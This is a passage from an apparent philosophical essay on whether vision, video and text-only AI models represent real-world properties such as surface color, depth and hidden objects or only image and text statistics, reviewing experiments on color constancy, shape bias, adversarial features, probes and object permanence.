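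The same tests apply to an artificial network if pixel values replace light at the eye. For a language model, the wording of a text corresponds to the light, and the fact it describes corresponds to the surface. The model should then respond similarly to different descriptions of one fact, but differently when similar wording describes different facts.

Failing a constancy test in one scene doesn't show that a state has proximal content. People also misjudge colors and sizes when cues are misleading, and a distal reading predicts such mistakes. The evidence for proximal content is stronger if the response keeps following a simple feature of the stimulus in ordinary scenes, where better cues to the object are available and the system has had the chance to learn them.

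## Do vision models represent surface colors or pixel values?

To test whether a vision model represents surface colors, researchers have to vary the paint on a surface and the light falling on it independently. This is rarely possible with photographs but easy with computer graphics, because a rendering program stores the reflectance of each surface and the spectrum of each lamp separately and computes the pixels from them. The surface in such an experiment is only an entry in a scene file, but it affects the pixels in the same way that the paint on a card affects the pixels of a photograph.

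### Naming the paint under changing light

In *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify the surface color of an object floating in a simulated room. The object had one of 2,115 shapes and the reflectance of one of 1,600 Munsell chips, which are standard painted color samples. It was lit by one of 279 natural illuminations. The input was a 128-by-128-pixel image, with three numbers per pixel for the responses of the three kinds of cone in the human eye. The light often changed an object's apparent color by more than the difference between neighboring chips, so a network that used only the object's own pixels would often choose the wrong chip.

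The researchers then tested the networks under four new lights and scored them with a color constancy index:

constancy index = 1 − (error in the chosen color / color shift caused by the light)

Suppose a yellowish light shifts a chip's color by 10 units. A network that still picks the right chip scores 1, and one that picks a chip 2 units away scores 0.8. A network that does not correct for the light is off by about 10 units and scores about 0.

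The main network, a small one called DeepCC, had a median score of 1. A network of the same design trained under a single light almost never came close to the right chip. DeepCC's better performance therefore came from varied lighting during training, as the history test in the previous section requires.

Next, the researchers altered the room without retraining the networks. In one condition, they removed the six colored patches normally on the back wall. In another, they replaced the patches with the same patches as they would look under neutral light. In a third, they cut out the object and pasted it into a room under neutral light. The table gives median constancy scores for DeepCC and for ResNet-50, a much larger standard network.

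| Scene | DeepCC | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal room | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| No patches | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Patches as under neutral light | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Whole room as under neutral light | −0.5 | −0.3 |

In the last condition, DeepCC did no better than the network trained under one light. It attributed the light's tint to the object's paint. One would expect this mistake if the network represented surface color, because everything around the object looked neutrally lit, and people would presumably make it too. But one would expect the same answers if the network represented how the object's pixels compare with the rest of the image.

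One such comparison is simply between the object and the walls. The walls, floor and ceiling had the same paint in every image, so a network could learn how they look in neutral light and attribute any difference to the tint of the lamp. The object's pixels relative to the wall's pixels would then identify the chip about as well as the surface does. This would also explain why ResNet-50 and three other networks lost almost nothing when the patches changed. A room with repainted walls would have tested this explanation, but the experiment didn't include one.

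The results do count against some other simple comparisons. A method that divides the image by its average color had a median score of only 0.48, and one that treats the brightest pixel as white did worse. Even a method that was given the true color of the lamp and applied one correction to the whole image scored only 0.65. Light bouncing off the walls makes the illumination vary from place to place, and DeepCC seems to have learned to allow for this.

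Flachot and colleagues also attached probes to DeepCC, which are small models trained to read a property off a network's activations. Color constancy, as measured by the probes, rose steadily from the first layer to the last, so it may be a mistake to ask what the network as a whole represents. Early activations could have contents closer to pixel values, while later ones have contents closer to surface colors. But a successful probe shows only that a layer contains the information, not that later layers use it.

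The networks also differed in how they arranged the colors. In one of DeepCC's later layers, the similarities among chips closely matched human color similarities, accounting for 91 percent of the variation in the chips' positions in Munsell's color space. The best figure for the other networks was 53 percent, although they named the paint more accurately. Training can't have taught DeepCC this arrangement directly, because the error score treated all wrong answers alike, however close they were to the right color. On Dalbey and Saad's theory, a state's inner structure determines the specific shade it presents. Two networks could therefore name paint equally well but differ in the shades they experienced, if they had experiences at all.

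### Repainting the surroundings

Heidari-Gorji and Gegenfurtner (2023), in *Object-based color constancy in a deep neural network*, trained a network to recognize the surface color at every pixel in images rendered under different lights. Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026), in *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model*, compared this network with 20 people in virtual reality. Each person memorized a gray lizard under neutral light, spent a minute under a test light, and then looked for the same lizard among five. Choosing the lizard with the original's reflectance counted as 100 percent constancy, and choosing the one that sent the eye the same light as the original had under neutral light counted as zero.

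The researchers retrained the later part of the network on the unaltered scenes, then tested both the network and the people with one cue disrupted at a time. To disrupt the local surround, they put the lizards on a leaf that reflected the same color whatever the light. To disrupt the brightest-region cue, they added a bright object that always looked neutral. They shifted the average color of the scene against the color of the light, either by adding colored objects or by repainting what was already there.

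The table gives the change in constancy, in percentage points, averaged over an indoor and an outdoor scene. The last column is for a simple algorithm that treats the brightest region as white.

| Change to the scene | People | Network | Brightest-region algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf of fixed color | −19 | −17 | +2 |
| Bright neutral object | −5 | −6 | −21 |
| Added colored objects | −18 | −51 | −37 |
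| Repainted surroundings | −74 | −83 | −10 |

The bright neutral object hardly affected the network, which is good evidence that the network doesn't rely on the brightest region, Balthazar's stand-in. But repainting the surroundings almost eliminated the network's color constancy. If the network represented the lizard's color relative to the scene's average color, that would explain the result about as well as if it represented the lizard's surface color. The network had also learned the original paint in these two scenes during retraining, so it might have failed simply because the paint had changed.

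People lost nearly as much constancy as the network, and few philosophers would conclude that people see only relations to a scene's average color. Repainting the scene to counteract the light also removes much of the evidence that the light is colored. So I would treat the failure as weak evidence about what either people or the network represent.

The results with the added objects also warrant caution. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues note that the network gave the five lizards such similar colors in this condition that tiny differences caused large swings in its score.

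They also measured how well each method's scores agreed with people's across all conditions, on a scale where 1 is the typical agreement between one person and the rest. The network reached 0.76 and the best simple algorithms about 0.57. In the indoor scene, however, the network's scores correlated with the human averages at 0.79, against 0.77 for an algorithm that assumes color differences at edges average out to gray. A fairly simple relation among pixels therefore predicts human performance in that scene almost as well as the network does.

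Even when many simple color statistics fail to explain people's judgments, another may succeed. Ponting, Morimoto and Smithson (2023) tested 60 models based on color statistics against people's ability to discriminate object colors under different lights, and none fitted every condition. Networks trained on people's responses predicted the results almost perfectly. After examining which parts of the image those networks relied on, the researchers restricted the statistics to the lower part of each object, and the simple models improved substantially.

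### Shadows, contrast and grain

The best evidence against a simple relation comes from a study of lightness, the gray-scale counterpart of color. In *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the reflectance and illumination at every pixel of a rendered scene. The training scenes had randomly chosen objects, surface patterns and lights, so the network couldn't rely on a wall, for example, always having the same paint.

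The researchers gave the network and nine people the same matching task. One gray patch lay in the shade of a large sphere and another lay under a lamp, and the task was to adjust the second patch until its surface matched the first. Their measure, the Thouless ratio, compares the chosen reflectance with the true one and with the one that would merely equate luminance:

constancy = (log chosen − log luminance match) / (log true − log luminance match)

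Suppose the shaded patch has a reflectance of 0.4 and the other patch receives twice as much light. Someone who matches luminance will choose a reflectance of 0.2 and score 0, while someone who matches the surface will choose 0.4 and score 1. A choice of 0.25 scores about 0.32, and 0.35 scores about 0.81. People's scores averaged below 0.4 in the unaltered scenes, and the network's averaged 0.79.

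In one condition, the researchers adjusted the reflectance around the second patch so that both patches had equally luminous surroundings. Anyone relying on local contrast would then match luminance. People's average fell to 0.09, but the network's didn't change reliably. When the researchers removed the shadows from the floor instead, the network did much worse and people did about as well as before. Some people said afterward that they hadn't noticed any missing shadows.

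The network's response therefore follows the surface when local contrast is misleading, and the human response mostly doesn't. If following a simple relation showed that a state has proximal content, these results would be stronger evidence of distal content in the network than in people. That conclusion seems wrong for human vision in general, because the scenes were artificial and human constancy is usually better in richer ones. But the comparison does suggest that dependence on a simple cue is weak evidence about content, since a state can represent a surface and still depend on a poor cue to it.

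The network's errors also fit a distal reading. Without the shadows, it estimated that both patches received about the same light, so it gave the brighter one a much higher reflectance. A person who overlooked a shadow would make the same two mistakes. The training partly explains this pattern, though, because it penalized the network whenever its two estimates didn't multiply to give the pixel value. An error in the light estimate would then tend to produce an error in the reflectance estimate, whatever the two estimates represented.

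In a follow-up experiment, Flachot and colleagues found that a network could learn to use the grain in rendered images as a cue to surface reflectance, while people's performance didn't depend on it. Many rendering programs trace random paths of light, which leaves shadowed regions grainier than bright ones. If two patches have the same luminance, the grainier one is probably in shadow, and so has the more reflective surface. A network that used this cue would show constancy even with no informative surroundings, and its response could be described well as a response to a particular combination of luminance and grain. The main experiment used a different rendering method to avoid this problem, but many large collections of synthetic images don't avoid it.

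### Learning without color labels

All of the networks so far learned from the correct reflectances, except those that Ponting and colleagues trained on human responses. On theories that base content on training, this favors the view that the networks represent surface color, because two images with the same object pixels could require different answers. The labels also came from the scene file, whereas labels on photographs record a person's judgment. Most vision models never receive such labels, and it is less clear what their training rewards.

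StyleGAN learned only to generate realistic pictures, such as images of bedrooms, from lists of numbers called latent variables. *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* (2023) reports that adding a suitable offset to these numbers makes StyleGAN produce a map of the room's albedo, or surface reflectance, and that another offset produces a map of its shading. StyleGAN had never seen such maps in training, and the method can't produce arbitrary transformations of an image, so the result probably reflects something about how StyleGAN generates pictures.

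The albedo maps also stay fairly stable when the lighting changes, which is evidence against the simplest proximal explanation, that they are lightly processed copies of the pixel values. A subtler proximal explanation could still be right, that the model keeps sharp differences between pixels and smooths out gradual ones. This would produce something like an albedo map because paint usually changes abruptly at an edge, while shading often changes gradually.

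The offset doesn't show that StyleGAN uses albedo when it makes an ordinary picture, either. Someone has to search for the offset that yields albedo, and StyleGAN might not otherwise use that information separately. A more direct experiment would change only the part of the inner state that carries a sofa's albedo. If StyleGAN uses that part to represent the sofa's surface color, the whole sofa should change color while its shadows stay where they are, and the light it reflects onto a nearby wall should change too. Changing the part that carries the lighting should alter the shadows but not the sofa's albedo map.

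Contrastive learning trains a network to match crops of the same photograph. Two crops of a beach at sunset will usually both contain a lot of orange and dark blue, while a crop of a forest will contain mostly green. A network can therefore match many crops by their color histograms, which record how much of each color an image contains, without recognizing anything in them. This shortcut lets the network succeed at the training task without learning what the designers wanted. The histogram is a property of the pixels, so it depends on both the colors of the surfaces and the light falling on them.

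Developers commonly block the shortcut by randomly distorting the colors of each crop. One crop of a red car may become greenish and another gray, and training still rewards the network for matching them. Training therefore favors ignoring the tint of the light, but it equally favors ignoring the color of the car. The network may respond to the car the same way at noon and at sunset only because it is insensitive to the car's color, in which case repainting the car wouldn't change its response either.

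The effect depends on the distortion. Halving every pixel value, as a dimmer lamp would, preserves the ratios between regions, so a network could ignore overall brightness and still represent one patch as twice as reflective as its neighbor. Rotating the hues or converting the image to gray doesn't match any ordinary change in lighting, and it encourages the network to discard color itself. Some color information may still survive in the activations, especially in earlier layers.

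If matching pairs showed one surface under different lights, and some mismatched pairs showed different paints under the same light, training could reward a network both for ignoring the light and for telling a red car from a blue one. The network might still learn only the ratios between the car's pixel values and those of its surroundings, unless the surroundings also changed.

### Being fooled and reciting the answer

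Vision-language models take in images and text and answer in words, so researchers can ask them about colors. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave 155 of these models 236 experiments on color, size and shape constancy. Performance varied widely, and doing well on shape didn't predict doing well on color and size. But many of the experiments adapted classic psychological tasks, which the models' training text may describe along with the expected answers.

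In the checker-shadow illusion, two squares of a checkerboard have the same pixel value, but one appears to be a light square in shadow and the other a dark square in full light. People see the first as lighter. A model that used only the pixel values of the two squares would call them equal, so giving the human answer is some evidence that a model is sensitive to context. But a model can also give that answer because it has read about the illusion. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025) therefore separates being susceptible to an illusion from knowing how it appears to people.

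A model can also recite the opposite answer, that two things that look different are the same. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested 15 models on 27 classic illusions and on altered versions in which the two things did differ. They counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both when asked whether the things were the same and when asked whether they were different. GPT-5 was right on 92 percent of the originals but only 4 percent of the altered versions. When the researchers removed the elements that cause the illusion, its accuracy on the altered images was 52 percent, so poor vision can't explain the whole failure. The model seems to have recognized the figure and given the familiar answer.

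Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, doing slightly better on the altered illusions than on the originals. Color also differed from other kinds of illusion. For Anthropic's models, a familiar figure lowered accuracy on altered images by about 26 points for length but only 2 points for color. For Google's models, the drops were about 19 and 12 points. So a model that recites answers about line lengths may not do the same with grays and colors.

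In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, on new drawings of 25 illusions. Each illusion had a reversed version, which should make the other side look lighter or longer, and a control without the elements that cause the illusion. A model that always said "left" would choose the illusory side half the time across the normal and reversed drawings. When allowed to reason before answering, Sonnet chose the illusory side whenever it named a side for the checker shadow and for simultaneous contrast, in which a gray patch looks lighter on a dark background. It did so even when the prompt stated that the grays were the same.

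When Watanabe asked what was physically the case, the illusory answers almost disappeared. The models could also usually detect a real 10 percent difference in the same displays. For some other figures, such as the Kanizsa triangle, the models gave the illusory answer even for the controls, which suggests recitation. The checker shadow and simultaneous contrast showed little sign of this, since the models usually called the control grays the same.

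These results make it unlikely that Sonnet was repeating a memorized answer about one picture. But it might have been applying a memorized rule, such as "gray looks lighter on a dark background", which would also give the right answer for new and reversed drawings. Watanabe acknowledges that the models may have learned how people describe such figures, and that the data can't distinguish this from a humanlike response to the image.

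The rule about dark backgrounds is also a relation among pixels, and it would explain both illusions without any estimate of paint or light. White's effect is harder for it to explain. Gray bars that replace parts of black stripes look lighter than gray bars that replace parts of white stripes, even when most of their border touches white, so simple contrast with neighboring regions predicts the opposite. When asked a neutral question, Sonnet chose the humanlike side 83 percent of the time with thinking but only 53 percent without it. Haiku with thinking did so 55 percent of the time. The evidence is therefore weakest where local contrast and human perception disagree, and thinking could help by letting the model recall the name of the effect.

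Models that have never learned from text can't repeat what people have written about illusions. Flachot and colleagues mention preliminary work in which networks of many designs produced lightness illusions similar to those people experience. They suggest that such errors may be by-products of using what is usual in natural scenes to interpret ambiguous images. For the checker shadow, this would mean that the network misjudges the pixel values because it correctly judges the surface colors of the squares in the picture.

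A vision-language model's answers alone can't show whether it represents surface colors or pixel values, because Sonnet's answer can be either that the two grays look different or that they are the same, depending on the question. Its activations may well carry information about both the pixel values and the apparent surfaces. A better experiment would be to find the activations that change when one square really is lighter, check whether the shadow changes them in the same way, and then alter them directly. If the model's answer no longer described the square as lighter, that answer would depend on how the model processed the image and would be much less likely to come from a remembered rule.

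## Do vision models represent objects or image statistics?

A photograph of an elephant is a grid of pixel values. It also contains patterns spread over many pixels, such as the fine gray wrinkles of the skin, and such a pattern can stay the same even if every pixel value changes. The elephant itself has a three-dimensional shape, stands at some distance from the camera, and continues to exist when a truck blocks it from view. A network that answers "elephant" could be responding to the pixel values, the patterns, or the elephant. If its states represent patterns in the image, their content is still proximal, however many pixels the patterns cover. The color networks raised a similar difficulty, because a relation between an object's pixels and its surroundings often explained their answers about as well as the paint did.

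### Cats with elephant skin

Researchers once commonly assumed that image classifiers recognize objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this assumption with 1,280 images that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. By texture they mean a region with the same statistics throughout, so a single bottle isn't a texture but a crowd of bottles side by side is. People and four networks sorted the images into 16 categories. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs. The score, called shape bias, counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

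shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9 percent. The networks ranged from 17.2 percent for VGG-16 to 42.9 percent for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1 percent. The score ignores answers that match neither cue, so it can mislead. A network that chose the shape for 200 of the images, the texture for 50 and something else for the other 1,030 would have a shape bias of 80 percent. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

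The training task explains much of the preference for texture. A modified ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how the patches fit together, had the right label among its top five predictions for 70 percent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with that of a randomly chosen painting. When the patch network was trained and tested on these images, its top-five accuracy was only 10 percent. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81 percent, compared with 22 percent when trained on the original photographs.

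The original networks and the retrained one could each have represented either objects or image statistics. Wrinkled gray skin belongs to an elephant as much as its shape does, so a state that represents the skin has distal content. The outline of a cat in a photograph is a flat curve in the image, so a network could follow outlines without representing anything solid. The patch network is better evidence for image statistics than the cat with elephant skin, because it did fairly well on ordinary photographs without combining the patches into an object.

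### Shape preference since 2018

Later researchers have found problems with the test. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a version of the images in which the conflicting texture fills only the object, not the background. This change raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted photographs had raised scores on the original test, although it shouldn't matter much if the score measures how well a network represents shape. A network might therefore improve its score by learning to ignore the background, without representing shapes any better. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also shows that outlines from the texture picture are still visible in some images, so a "texture" answer may depend on shape.

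With those reservations, shape preference seems to depend heavily on training. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks shift toward shape when trained with images adapted to imitate the development of human sight. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard vision encoders still mostly favored texture on a small set of images with conflicting shape and texture, while models trained with language guidance shifted markedly toward shape. The preference for texture therefore isn't limited to old networks, but training can change it.

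### Patterns that people can't see

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so slightly that people notice nothing, although a network now classifies it wrongly. Many researchers saw such errors as flukes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that they come from patterns that really do help to predict the label. They call any function f that assigns a number to an image a feature. If the label y is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and δ is a change too small to notice, then:

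usefulness = average of y × f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ)

Suppose a feature averages 0.3 on cats and −0.3 on dogs, so its usefulness is 0.3. If an unnoticeable change to the image can always move the feature by 0.5 in the wrong direction, its robust usefulness is −0.2. Such a feature helps a network classify ordinary photographs but misleads it on altered ones. Ordinary training does nothing to keep a network from using the feature, because the error score depends only on whether the network's labels are correct.

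To test whether networks can learn from such features alone, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabeled. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, altered it slightly so that a standard network classified it as a cat, and labeled it "cat". They trained a new network on thousands of these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. In one version, they chose each new label at random. In another, the old label determined the new one, so every dog might be labeled "cat", for example. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and on a reduced version of ImageNet.

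| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label set by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, the new networks classified ordinary photographs correctly far more often than chance. A network that had learned to call visible dogs "cats" would get ordinary dogs wrong every time, so the new networks must have learned something from the alterations that also occurs in unaltered photographs of cats.

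Not every adversarial example works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the invisible features are as useful as ordinary ones, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

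A pattern also isn't proximal just because people can't see it. Bees, for example, use ultraviolet markings to find flowers, and flowers are distal. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the features respond to small but predictive parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the network's state might represent whiskers, and would do so mistakenly when the input is the altered image of a dog.

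But the alteration doesn't give the dog a cat's whiskers, and the rest of the dog is still clearly visible. Misleading scenes are weak evidence for proximal content when they remove the good cues, as the repainted rooms did in the color experiments. An altered photograph keeps almost all of those cues, yet the network's answer still follows the faint pattern. This is probably the best evidence that ordinary classifiers represent something closer to an image statistic than to an animal.

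### Depth in an unfinished picture

Evidence from other models suggests that they represent the scene. Stable Diffusion generates a picture from a text prompt by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Its first version learned from flat images without any depth measurements. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, attached probes to its activations while it generated pictures in 15 steps. One probe had to mark which pixels belonged to the main foreground object, and another had to estimate relative depth at every pixel. Both were linear, meaning they could only take weighted sums of activations, so they could compute little on their own.

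The researchers scored the foreground probe by overlap:

overlap = 2 × shared area / (area of first region + area of second region)

In the final step, the probe's average overlap was 0.85, which is the overlap between two regions of 100 pixels that share 85. On a copy of the network with random weights, its best overlap was 0.30. The average depth error was 0.47 for the trained network and, at best, 0.95 for the random one. The comparison with random weights is important because a network this large has so many activations that a probe can find an accidental correlation with almost anything.

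The information also appeared early. By step 5, while the picture was still mostly noise, the foreground probe had an average overlap of 0.84. A similar probe on the component that converts between pixels and the model's compressed format reached only 0.15. A separate depth-estimation network failed on the unfinished pictures until step 11, so the model's depth information isn't just a lightly processed version of what those pictures show.

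### What an intervention adds

As with the color networks, finding depth with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. Suppose one unit's activation always equals the distance to the nearest object, but every weight leading out of the unit is zero. A probe would read the distance perfectly, although the unit has no effect on the rest of the network. Similarly, a network given a single photograph gets all its information about that scene from the pixels, so a powerful enough probe could estimate depth directly from the image, even though the image doesn't use depth.

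To test whether the model uses this information, Chen and colleagues changed the activations during the first few steps until the foreground probe placed the object 90 to 120 pixels away in each direction. They kept the prompt and the starting noise the same. In the resulting pictures, the main object's median overlap with the chosen position was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object's original position. A similar change to the depth activations reduced the median error, measured against the altered depth map, from 1.02 to 0.63.

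This experiment could easily have had the opposite result. The researchers searched for a change in the activations that would produce the probe output they wanted, and they might have found one that changed the probe's output without affecting anything the model uses, much like an adversarial example. But the objects in the pictures moved roughly as intended, so the probe must have detected something that helps to determine the picture.

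But the intervention doesn't show how distal the content is. The researchers got their depth labels by running a second network on the finished pictures, and they judged the altered pictures the same way. The results therefore fit the content "there is something near here" about as well as "the pixels here look like something near". Some hand-made examples slightly favor the first. The researchers inserted an extra object and increased its depth by altering only a depth map, which contains no blur. Some of the new pictures still showed the object out of focus, as a camera focused on something closer might.

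A street invented by a generator has no actual depth, so it is also odd to ask whether the generator's depth state is correct. The state is more like an artist's plan for a picture than a perception of a street. If it represents depth, it represents distances in the scene the picture will show.

### A chair from behind

*Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (El Banani, Raj and colleagues, 2024) compared actual depth in real photographs with the depth that probes could recover from models trained in several ways, without changing the models' weights. A probe on DINOv2, which learned from photographs without labels, recovered depth maps detailed enough to show a cow's ear, and also did well on the direction that each surface faces. A probe on CLIP, which learned by matching images with captions, recovered little more than rough rules such as "floor pixels are close". A rule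 like this can look convincing in pictures of rooms, where floors are nearly always at the bottom, but the probe's mistakes were clearer for objects photographed from many angles. *ImageNet3D* (2024) likewise found that simple probes could estimate the orientation of objects from models with no three-dimensional training, and DINOv2 again did best.

In a second test, El Banani and colleagues compared activations directly, without a probe. They took a patch in one photograph and found the patch with the most similar activations in another photograph of the same thing. If the activations represented a particular point on a solid object, the match should be that same point from any angle where it is visible. The models did well when the camera had moved only a little, but much worse as the angle grew. Stable Diffusion fell from among the best models at small angles to among the worst at large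 ones, and it failed to match parts of an eagle when the picture was turned on its side.

With chairs, Stable Diffusion made more specific mistakes, matching one leg with a different leg or one corner of the seat with another. El Banani and colleagues suggest that its states combine the kind of part with its position in the picture, as in "the chair leg on the right". That description is partly distal, since a leg is part of a chair, and partly proximal, since "on the right" here refers to a position in the picture. Such states would also explain why models' scores on single-photograph tests, such as depth, correlated strongly with each other (above 0.82) but much less with their scores on matching across large changes of angle.

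El Banani and colleagues conclude that the models are consistent within a view but not in three dimensions. They add that the models may still resemble people, because some theories hold that people also recognize shapes through a set of linked views. The matching test may also miss information, since it compares whole activations without giving extra weight to the parts that carry shape. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025), which probes video models directly for three-dimensional properties, finds that depth and consistency across views aren't always the best measures.

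### When the ball rolls behind a screen

When a ball rolls behind a screen, the ball still exists but no pixels show it. A state that still represents the ball can't be responding to its present appearance. A defender of proximal content could say that the state represents earlier pixels or predicts later ones. But earlier pixels are a poor guide if the object moves while it is hidden. If someone puts a ball under a cup and slides the cup across the table, the ball is no longer where it was last visible.

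Psychologists study this ability in infants by staging impossible events, such as a ball that never comes out from behind a screen, and measuring how long the infants look. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) adapted the method for V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. This model has an encoder, which turns video into activations, and a predictor, which learns to estimate the encoder's activations for hidden parts of the video. The researchers measured surprise by the size of the prediction error. They showed V-JEPA matched pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and counted how often the impossible one caused the larger error.

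V-JEPA was tested on pairs of videos in which one video is impossible, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. It identified the impossible video in 98 percent of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, and in 66 and 62 percent on two others. On the IntPhys pairs about object permanence, a smaller version averaged 85.7 percent, compared with 51.4 percent for untrained networks, but it was not reliably better than they were on solidity or collisions. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks, as did two vision-language models from 2024 that had to identify the impossible video in words.

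A large error when the ball fails to reappear shows that V-JEPA predicted something else for those frames, but not that any state represented the ball while it was hidden. The model might have learned only that things which disappear at one edge of a screen tend to appear at the other.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, examined the hidden period itself in a later model, V-JEPA 2. They rendered pairs of videos that were identical except in a region the model couldn't see, where a ball kept moving in one video and vanished in the other. The predictor estimated the encoder's activations for the hidden region, and they checked which video the estimate matched better. For one version of the model, the estimate better matched the video with the ball in 92 percent of scenes at first, but in none about a quarter of a second later. For a ball that had stopped before it was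 hidden, the average was 41 percent, while copying the last visible activations would have scored 97 or 98.

The encoder had the missing information. A probe on its activations detected the ball perfectly while the ball was visible. After a box had closed over the ball, the activations for the box still revealed what was inside for the remaining 3.5 seconds of the video. But when Xie and Alanwar applied the same probe to the predictor's estimate half a second after the box had closed, it found the ball in only 2 percent of scenes. The predictor barely used information that was easy to decode from the encoder. Even the encoder's success is limited evidence of object permanence, because the encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames in which the ball was visible.

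The failure partly depends on how researchers query the model. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90 percent of the surrounding video, as in the model's original training, the same version tracked the moving ball for about 1.1 seconds. Even in the main test, the estimate never quite matched the one for a scene with no ball.

After only 3,000 more training steps, on synthetic videos of balls in boxes, the predictor always predicted the ball when the box opened, and its IntPhys score rose from 84.2 to 93.3 percent. But training on scenes in which nothing moved raised the score to 93.8 percent, and training on scenes in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame raised it to 88.7 percent. A high IntPhys score is therefore weak evidence that a model represents hidden objects. The retrained predictor also tended to keep predicting the ball after later frames showed that it was gone,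 which looks more like a general tendency to predict balls than a way of tracking a particular one.

### Lifting the wrong cup

Video generators have to produce the missing object, so their mistakes are visible. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), current generators capture regularities that accompany physical behavior, such as the tendency of things to fall, but don't enforce physical laws. But *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested a video model on an object that swings when its support moves, and the model's videos obeyed a nonlinear law of motion in cases it hadn't trained on, even though its training objective didn't include the law. The model couldn't make the object swing when given only a single frame, however. A generator can therefore fail to continue a scene because it can't work out the present state, even if it has learned how such states change.

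In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 video models the first half of an animated scene and asked for the rest. In one scene, three colored balls roll into a tunnel, and Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 produced four at the other end. In another, a ball is under the front cup of three identical cups on a turntable, and the turntable makes a half turn. Seedance 2.5 animated the turn correctly but lifted the cup that was now at the front, where the ball had last been visible. A model that stored only the ball's position in the picture would make this mistake.

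Zhang and colleagues also trained their own model on 1.5 million animations from the same 150 scene-making programs, and it lifted the correct cup. In blind comparisons by 20 people, it ranked third overall and first among the models that directly extend a video. These rankings measure people's preferences, not how often a model was correct. The trained model might also have learned a rule for this kind of scene, such as lifting the back cup after a half turn, so Zhang and colleagues designed some scenes in which position alone doesn't give the answer. In one, two marked boxes close over different objects and trade places, and the model has to show each object still inside its own box.

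## Can a model trained only on text represent anything beyond text?

A video model trained on real footage receives pixels that depend on light from actual balls and cups. A text-only model receives only text, in which the word "ball" was written by people who have seen balls, have read about them or are making one up. Whether the model's internal states could represent balls, or only facts about words, depends on what connects a state to the thing it represents.

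### An octopus on the telegraph line

The best-known case against text-only models representing anything beyond text comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). In its thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders with the sort of replies the other would have sent. The islander's word "coconut" refers to coconuts, but the octopus has never encountered a coconut and can't connect the signal with one, so it seems unable to represent coconuts at all.

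Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually give itself away, for example when the islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore change the story so that the islanders might never notice the switch. The octopus's replies still seem to have no meaning except what the islanders read into them. This version of the argument doesn't predict that the octopus will fail at anything, so good performance couldn't refute it.

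Bender and Koller asked whether a model could learn what words mean from their form alone. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, replies that a system can learn more from data than the data explicitly contain. For example, models come to encode parts of speech even though nobody labels the nouns and verbs in the training text. He treats the relation between a word and an object as a harder problem. A model could presumably learn to predict text in an invented language whose expressions had no relation to anything in the world, so skill at prediction can't be what connects a model's internal states to the world.

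### Traces of the world in text

English differs from that invented language because the world has influenced what people write in it. People write "Warsaw" near "Poland" partly because the Polish government sits there. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe this influence as an imprint that the world leaves on language. Word order can also carry this imprint, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", where the verbs follow the order of Caesar's actions. Light carries traces of a surface in a broadly similar way, and nobody thinks that depending on light cuts vision off from surfaces.

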